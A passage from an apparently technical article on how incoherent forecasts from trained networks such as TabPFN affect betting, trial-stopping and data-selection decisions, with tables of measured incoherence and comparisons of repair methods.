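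On the classification datasets, one of the methods compared was the full Laplace approximation, which replaces a logistic regression's posterior with a normal distribution centered at the posterior's peak. TabPFN ran with and without its usual preprocessing, which rescales and transforms the data before they enter the network. In the table, the first number for TabPFN is without preprocessing and the second is with it.

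| Dataset | Ratio, Laplace | Ratio, TabPFN | Log loss, Laplace | Log loss, TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 0.003 | 0.190 / 0.098 | 0.352 | 0.211 / 0.218 |
| Cleveland heart disease | 0.004 | 0.046 / 0.054 | 1.043 | 0.946 / 0.916 |
| German credit | 0.001 | 0.071 / 0.425 | 0.490 | 0.497 / 0.512 |
| Vehicle silhouettes | 0.007 | 0.142 / 0.248 | 0.449 | 0.340 / 0.348 |
| Breast cancer | 0.004 | 0.048 / 0.126 | 0.094 | 0.049 / 0.034 |

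On each of these datasets, TabPFN's ratio was at least ten times that of the Laplace approximation. Yet one of the two versions of TabPFN had the lowest log loss of all the models on seven of the eight datasets. This fits the third view well, since the best forecasts usually came from a model that updates less coherently than simpler ones. It does not contradict the first view, because the Laplace approximation has an easier task. With a few hundred rows, the posterior of a logistic regression is often close to normal, whereas TabPFN has to approximate predictions under a far richer prior.

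The shifts behind these ratios may also be small. Suppose a coin has landed heads in half of 400 flips and the update adds 100 more. Under the uniform prior, the forecast typically moves by about 0.011, so an average shift of 0.0035 gives a ratio of 0.1. A low ratio would not show that a model has a prior, because an ordinary logistic regression that uses only its best-fitting weights, with no posterior, had a median ratio below 0.01.

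The betting test never rejected coherence for TabPFN. Reason and colleagues estimate that it would have needed between 127 and 585 rounds to do so, depending on the dataset and version, so 128 rounds were usually too few. Their estimated ratios are several standard errors above zero and are better evidence of incoherence. However, these standard errors leave out the variation between splits, which was considerable for the other approximate models.

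Preprocessing changed the ratio by up to a factor of six, on the German credit data, but hardly changed the log loss. TabPFN's software refits its transformations whenever the table changes, so adding rows also changes the values the network receives for the old ones. Part of the incoherence therefore depends on software settings. The second view does not easily explain this, because rescaling a table differently should not make an opinion about it more or less precise. But preprocessing is not the only source of incoherence, since the ratio was still clearly above zero without it, and on the Australian credit data the ratio was higher without preprocessing than with it.

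### Random noise with a high ratio

BART, another model in the comparison, is a real example of one prior plus random noise. It is a Bayesian method based on decision trees, and it draws samples from its posterior with a Markov chain. Its median ratio on the datasets with numerical outcomes was 0.71, much higher than TabPFN's and close to the 0.90 of CatBoost, a popular tree-based method without a posterior.

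Reason and colleagues reran BART's sampler on the original data with different random seeds. The squared average shift was 1.1 to 1.2 times as large as when they added observations. Most of BART's incoherence therefore comes from running the sampler too briefly. Each forecast uses 100 draws from one run, but on two of the datasets these were worth only about two independent draws. A forecast from one run is much noisier than the average over many reruns, and the difference between them appears as a shift.

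This check does not work for TabPFN, because its forecasts do not vary between runs. The closest equivalent would be to train several copies and compare their average signed shifts for the same table and the same kind of update. If the shifts point in different directions, the incoherence comes mostly from errors that vary between training runs, as expected from one prior plus noise. If they agree, the copies share a systematic error, caused by the architecture, the training procedure or the preprocessing. Reason and colleagues tested one set of published weights and reported only squared shifts, so their TabPFN results are compatible with both explanations.

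## What incoherent predictions do to decisions

The measurements so far do not show which of the three descriptions best fits a trained network. The answer matters to a user only if the descriptions would lead to different decisions. Betting is the simplest case to examine, because a bet ties money directly to a probability.

### A sure loss from trades at two times

The coin network's prices for heads are 0.50 before any flips, 0.70 after a head and 0.36 after a tail. Four trades made before the first flip were enough to guarantee a loss for someone using these prices. Reason and colleagues adapt a construction by the philosophers Paul Teller and David Lewis, in which an exploiter trades with the user both before and after the first flip. The table shows the user's gains and losses when the construction is applied to a ticket that pays 1 if the second flip lands heads.

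| User's transaction | First flip heads | First flip tails |
|---|---|---|
| Before any flips: sell the ticket | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Before any flips: buy a contract that pays the ticket's price after the first flip | −0.53 | −0.53 |
| After the first flip: collect on the contract | +0.70 | +0.36 |
| After the first flip: buy a ticket at the new price | −0.70 | −0.36 |
| After the second flip: the two tickets cancel | 0 | 0 |
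| Total | −0.03 | −0.03 |

The contract costs 0.53, the network's expected future forecast. The user again loses 0.03 whatever happens, although each trade looked fair at the time.

Larger stakes would multiply the loss, so its size means little without a limit on the stakes. Reason and colleagues require that the user's money always cover the largest possible payout on everything the user has sold. Let D be the total variation distance between the current and the expected future forecast, here 0.03. A user who starts with 1 and sells α tickets has 1 − αD left after the first trades and may owe α. The stake α therefore cannot exceed 1/(1 + D), and the largest sure loss is

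D/(1 + D) = 0.03/1.03, or about 2.9% of the initial wealth.

No other set of trades can guarantee a larger loss. Trades after the update are fair under the updated forecasts, and so are bets on the update itself. Only contracts on the target that the user signs before the update can have an expected loss, which is at most D times the range of their payoffs. If the sure loss is L, the rule on payouts limits that range to 1 − L. So L is at most D(1 − L), which means L is at most D/(1 + D).

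The exploiter needs to know the network's forecasts before and after the update and which data the user will add, but nothing about the coin. Anyone with access to the network can find these forecasts by running it on each possible result, although a table with many possible updates may require hundreds of runs. The exploit also works only if the user keeps trading at the network's prices. A user who did so with ten coins in turn would lose about 26% of their money.

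### A loss without an exploiter

An incoherent plan can waste money even if nobody is trying to exploit it. Suppose an ordinary market sells the ticket for 0.515 before any flips, for 0.69 after a head and for 0.34 after a tail. With even odds on the first flip, the later prices average 0.515, so the market is coherent. Anyone who buys after the first flip also pays a fee of 0.005.

A user who relies on the direct forecast of 0.50 does not buy the ticket at 0.515 before the first flip. After a head, the ticket costs 0.695 including the fee and is worth 0.70 by the network's forecast, so the user buys. After a tail, it costs 0.345 and is worth 0.36, so the user also buys. The user therefore buys whichever way the first flip lands, and waiting only raises the average cost from 0.515 to 0.52.

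The user loses because they made a plan using one forecast and later revised it using others. A coherent forecaster who expected to buy after either result, and to pay more on average by waiting, would have bought at the start.

### Which decisions depend on coherence

Many decisions involve no such revision. A lender deciding today whether to accept applicant A needs only A's current probability of default. If that probability is accurate, it doesn't matter how the network would have changed it after another applicant's result. In the comparison on real tables, TabPFN usually had the lowest log loss despite its incoherence, so it would have been the better tool for such one-shot choices.

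A decision that depends on several outcomes at once needs a joint forecast, not just a separate forecast for each outcome. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) illustrates this with two coins that have the same forecast for a single flip but different joint forecasts. For example, a coin known to be fair and a coin that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails both have a 0.50 chance of heads on the next flip, but the chance of two heads in a row is 0.25 for the first coin and 0.50 for the second. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) showed that good performance requires accurate joint forecasts in a broad class of problems, including choices among combinations and repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs.

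An incoherent network may imply more than one joint forecast for the same events. In the lender's example, the probability that both A and B default is 0.058 if B's result arrives first and 0.080 if A's does. If a double default would cost the lender an extra million, the expected extra cost is 58,000 in one order and 80,000 in the other, but the lender has to set aside a single reserve.

Coherence matters most directly when someone acts before an update and judges the action by the forecasts made after the update. To test such cases, Reason and colleagues propose replacing the current forecast with the expected future forecast throughout the calculation behind a choice. If the choice stays the same, they call the procedure "action coherent". This is weaker than coherence, because a gap between the two forecasts may be too small to change the ranking of the options, or may affect all options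 equally.

### Stopping a trial early

Falck and colleagues give the example of a drug company that tests a new headache medicine against ibuprofen on 100 patients, 50 in each group, and records who is free of symptoms after four hours. When half the results are in, the company must decide whether to continue. It gives the results to a language model, which generates the missing patients one after another. The company repeats this many times and continues the trial if, on average, the new medicine does sufficiently better in the completed datasets.

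Falck and colleagues advise against trusting this procedure. The trial's design makes the order of the patients irrelevant, but an incoherent model's answer may change if it generates patient 100 before patient 51.

For a coherent model, the average share of symptom-free patients in the completed trial also follows from the current forecast, without any simulation. Suppose instead that 25 patients have taken the new medicine so far, and that the model forecasts with the uniform prior's formula plus a constant 0.01. Because each simulated success raises the later forecasts, the model adds about 0.34 successes too many over the 25 missing patients, which raises the final share in this group by 0.7 percentage points. This bias is small compared with the variation between simulated trials, but averaging over many trials removes the variation and leaves the bias. If the comparison is close to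 the company's threshold, the bias can change the decision.

The company also needs to know whether the other 50 patients would reduce its uncertainty enough to justify their cost. It can estimate this from the variation between simulated trials only if the model learns from simulated patients at a suitable rate. If the model is overconfident after few observations, as GPT-3.5 was with coin flips, the company would underestimate how much it could learn from the remaining patients and might stop the trial too early.

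### Three formulas for the value of an observation

The same question arises whenever data are expensive and a researcher has to choose which observation to collect next. A standard answer is to choose the one expected to provide the most information about a target. Measuring this requires the entropy of a forecast, which is its expected log loss if outcomes follow it. Entropy is zero when the forecast is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. There are three common formulas for the expected gain:

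- The entropy formula takes the entropy of the current forecast and subtracts the average entropy after the observation.
- The mutual-information formula subtracts the same average from the entropy of the expected future forecast.
- The KL formula takes the average KL divergence between the updated forecast and the current one.

All three formulas give the same number when the predictions are coherent, so researchers choose among them for convenience. But incoherent predictions can make the formulas rank the candidates differently.

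Suppose the lender can pay to learn whether B or C repaid, to improve the forecast for A. As before, learning B's result would change A's probability of default from 0.40 to either 0.58 or 0.39, for a probability-weighted average of 0.409. Learning C's result would change it to 0.45 or 0.35 with equal probability, for an average of exactly 0.40.

| Formula | Gain from B's result (nats) | Gain from C's result (nats) |
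|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.0031 | 0.0052 |
| Mutual information | 0.0066 | 0.0052 |
| KL | 0.0068 | 0.0052 |

A lender using the entropy formula would pay for C's result, and a lender using either of the other two would pay for B's. The gap of 0.009 in the forecast for A more than halves the entropy formula's value for B but barely changes the KL formula's. Reason and colleagues show that small gaps generally affect the entropy formula more than the KL formula. Halving the gap would roughly halve the entropy formula's deviation from the mutual-information formula, but it would reduce the KL formula's deviation to a quarter of its size.

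The mutual-information formula is equivalent to measuring how much the updated forecasts differ from one another, so it doesn't count an increase in confidence that would occur whatever the result. The entropy formula does count it, even though an approximate network may become more confident for reasons unrelated to the data. Reason and colleagues stress, however, that none of the formulas is correct for an incoherent network, because its current forecast and its expected future forecast disagree, and either could be more accurate.

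### What the wrong observations cost

Reason and colleagues compared the formulas using a regression model that fits curves made of 100 random waves. The model's exact posterior is available, but they made predictions with a mean-field approximation, which treats the model's parameters as independent. They started with 25 points and added 100 more from a pool of 1,000, using one of the formulas to choose each point. They repeated this for 100 simulated problems.

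The table shows the increase in average log loss compared with using the exact posterior to choose points. The final predictions always came from the mean-field approximation, so the differences in loss are due only to which points were chosen.

| Method for choosing points | Excess log loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Entropy formula | 0.270 |
| Random choice | 0.156 |
| Mutual-information formula | 0.008 |
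| Entropy formula, forecast made coherent over 5% of the pool | 0.054 |
| Entropy formula, forecast made coherent over 10% of the pool | 0.014 |
| Entropy formula, forecast made coherent over the whole pool | 0.002 |

Selecting 100 points with the entropy formula produced worse data than selecting them at random. On average, the mutual-information formula selected only 13 of the same points. For the last three rows, Reason and colleagues solved for a current forecast equal to the average of the model's forecasts after imagined results at a sample of the pool. A small random sample was enough to remove most of the damage.

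The mutual-information formula did not help in every setting. When the researchers reduced the noise in the data, the mean-field approximation's uncertainty estimates were badly wrong, and the excess loss was 0.920 nats with the formula and 0.929 with random choice. Making the forecast coherent over 5% of the pool, which also changes its uncertainty estimates, reduced the excess loss to 0.033 nats.

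A second experiment tested eight approximate models on 1,000 classification problems. Each model had 24 labelled points and chose one of ten batches of five additional points. The entropy and mutual-information formulas selected different batches in 26% to 80% of decisions, depending on the model. The KL and mutual-information formulas did so in only 1% to 20%. Reason and colleagues suggest the KL formula as a substitute because it is also easier to compute.

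The table below shows five of the eight models. The incremental transformer, trained on simulated problems, is the closest to a PFN. Bayes by backprop is a variational method, and MC dropout randomly switches off parts of a network to produce varied predictions. The table gives the extra loss from following the entropy formula when there is a disagreement, rounded to one significant figure. The last column gives each model's error before it receives new data.

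| Model | Incoherence ratio | Decisions where entropy and mutual information differ | Cost per disagreement (nats) | KL divergence from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental transformer | 0.010 | 26% | 0.004 | 0.168 |
| Full Laplace approximation | 0.019 | 33% | 0.02 | 0.270 |
| Bayes by backprop | 0.010 | 80% | 0.03 | 0.362 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.018 | 52% | 0.04 | 0.406 |
| MC dropout | 0.117 | 54% | 0.06 | 0.478 |

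The incremental transformer and Bayes by backprop have the same incoherence ratio, but the loss from a disagreement is almost nine times as large with Bayes by backprop. Across all eight models, the average loss from a disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the error in the last column and only 0.24 with the incoherence ratio. The ratio was more closely related to how strongly incoherence distorted the scores of the candidate batches, with an average rank correlation of 0.73. It is therefore useful for judging whether a choice may change, but not how large the resulting loss would be.

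In a single case, either formula may lead to the lower loss. The entropy formula led to a higher average loss for every approximate model, though for the transformer the difference was within two standard errors of zero. When the formulas disagreed, however, the entropy formula selected the better batch 37% to 49% of the time. The experiments did not include TabPFN, so the effect of its predictions on such decisions is unknown.

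### One ticket, three views

Suppose that before any flips, somebody gives a user one chance to buy the ticket on the second flip for 0.515. A user who wants to maximize expected winnings buys if the probability of heads is above 0.515.

| Basis for the decision | Probability of heads | Decision at 0.515 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct forecast | 0.50 | Decline |
| Expected future forecast | 0.53 | Buy |
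| One prior plus error: reconciled by least squares | 0.521 | Buy |
| One prior plus error: uniform training prior | 0.50 | Decline |
| Set of priors: worst-case rule | 0.50 to 0.53 | Decline |
| Set of priors: rules that keep every defensible option | 0.50 to 0.53 | Either |
| Prediction rule without a prior | From the route with the better record | Depends on the record |

The first view gives two answers because users may disagree about which prior lies behind the network. Someone who believes the uniform prior suits the coin can ignore the network and use 0.50. Someone who knows only the network's outputs has to reconcile them, and the result depends on the distance measure. Minimizing the sum of absolute changes gives 0.545, a clear reason to buy. Minimizing the average KL divergence gives 0.515, which equals the price to three decimals.

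On the second view, the ticket's expected profit lies between −0.015 and +0.015. No prior over coins fits all the network's forecasts, so the user has to adopt this range as a convention. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) compares several ways to choose with such a range. The worst-case rule, Γ-maximin, selects the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Declining guarantees zero profit, so the user declines, and would also refuse to sell the ticket at 0.515. The opposite rule, Γ-maximax, selects the option whose highest expected value is greatest, so the user buys.

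Other rules only eliminate options. Maximality removes an option if a single alternative is better under every distribution in the set. E-admissibility keeps an option only if it is best under at least one distribution. Here, both rules allow the user to buy or decline. As *Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020) points out, both reduce to maximizing expected value when the set contains one distribution, but they can differ when it contains more. Suppose the user could also buy half a ticket for half the price plus a fee of 0.001. At every probability in the range, either buying the whole ticket or declining is better, so E-admissibility rules out the half ticket. Maximality allows it because neither alternative is better across the whole range.

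The choice among these rules matters more when decisions follow one another. According to *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued for E-admissibility over the worst-case rule in sequential problems. But E-admissibility doesn't recommend a choice for this ticket.

On the third view, the user looks up how well the two routes have predicted the second flips of similar coins. The routes have equal log loss if 51.5% of those flips landed heads. If more did, the expected future forecast has the better record and the user buys. This advice is clear but requires a lot of data. If the true share of heads is 53%, the user needs about 4,400 coins before the observed share typically exceeds 51.5% by two standard errors. The record also applies only to the use that produced it. *Safe Probability* (2016) generalizes this idea by showing that a distribution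 can predict some quantities terribly without doing harm, as long as nobody uses it for those.

So the choice of description can change the decision, but only for a narrow range of prices. Everyone in the table would buy at 0.49 and decline at 0.54. If the true probability lies between 0.50 and 0.53, a wrong decision at a price of 0.515 costs at most 0.015 on average.

### Why a coherent forecast can always score better

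A theorem seems to favour reconciliation regardless of the view. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) score forecasts for a list of events by adding up a penalty for each one. The penalty must be continuous. It must also be proper, meaning that a forecaster minimizes the expected penalty only by stating their real probability. Squared error and log loss both qualify. The paper proves that for any incoherent list, some coherent list has a strictly lower total penalty whatever happens, and that no list has this advantage over a coherent one. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) notes that the result assumes the total is a sum of separate penalties (an additive rule).

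The coin network's two probabilities of heads on the second flip, 0.50 and 0.53, are incoherent because they are for the same event. Under squared error, their total penalty is 0.4709 if the flip lands heads and 0.5309 if it lands tails. Replacing both with 0.515 lowers the total by 0.00045 in either case.

The theorem guarantees an improvement only in the total. If heads has a probability of 0.53, then 0.515 is a better forecast than 0.50 but a worse one than 0.53. A single forecast for a single event is already coherent, and no other number would do better both when the coin lands heads and when it lands tails. The theorem also doesn't show that the nearest coherent forecast is accurate. If heads has a probability of 0.80, replacing the two answers with 0.515 leaves the user about as badly informed as before.

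The theorem also does not require a prior over fixed sources. Predd and colleagues call a list of forecasts coherent if at least one joint distribution fits it. If the user drops the direct forecast for the second flip, the sequence probabilities implied by the network's other forecasts are coherent, even though they fit no prior over coins. A user who chooses one way to compute the probabilities and uses it consistently therefore avoids the theorem's penalty.

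### What each repair fixes

Several methods make a network's outputs more consistent, but they help with different decisions.

| Repair | What it improves | What can remain wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Average over orders of the data | Dependence on past order | The gap between current and expected future forecasts |
| Average over trained copies | Errors that vary between copies | Shared errors and incoherence |
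| Reconcile by least squares | Consistency among the listed forecasts | Their accuracy, and all forecasts not on the list |
| Use the mutual-information or KL formula | The choice of new data | Every forecast |
| Make the current forecast coherent over a sample of inputs | The choice of new data | The forecasts after the update |
| Fine-tune on a self-consistency loss | Drift over repeated answers | Factual errors |

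For a one-shot choice, averaging over trained copies is the most relevant repair in the table because it reduces error directly. A user choosing new data can start by changing the formula, which requires no new training. Reason and colleagues consider exact coherence computationally intractable for accurate models in general, so it is not currently an option for TabPFN.

Fine-tuning also changes the forecasts. Kim and colleagues prove that if it reduces the KL divergence between forecasts at different steps to ε, the remaining drift is at most proportional to √ε. On all three benchmarks, their fine-tuned Llama model with five seed answers had a squared error 0.011 to 0.051 lower than asking once, with little change in accuracy. They caution that the method stabilizes a model's answers whether or not they are correct.

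Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether removing inconsistencies improves forecasts of real events. They asked 2024 language models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, about logically related questions. One of their ten checks compares a direct probability with the average of two conditional ones, as in the coin example. They scored each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by trading against the model, and counted a score of 0.01 or more as a failure. That threshold is equivalent to giving two rival parties a combined 110% chance of winning an election. By the same formula, giving heads 0.50 and tails 0.47 scores 0.0009, so the coin network's two answers would pass.

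More consistent models also tended to forecast better, and for some checks the correlation with squared error exceeded 0.9. Paleka and colleagues then built a forecaster that generates related questions and adjusts a model's answers until no trader could profit from them. The adjusted answers were more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment but not on other checks, and they predicted real events no more accurately. The correlation probably arises because more capable models are both more consistent and more accurate. If so, removing a weaker model's inconsistencies would not give it the knowledge it lacks.
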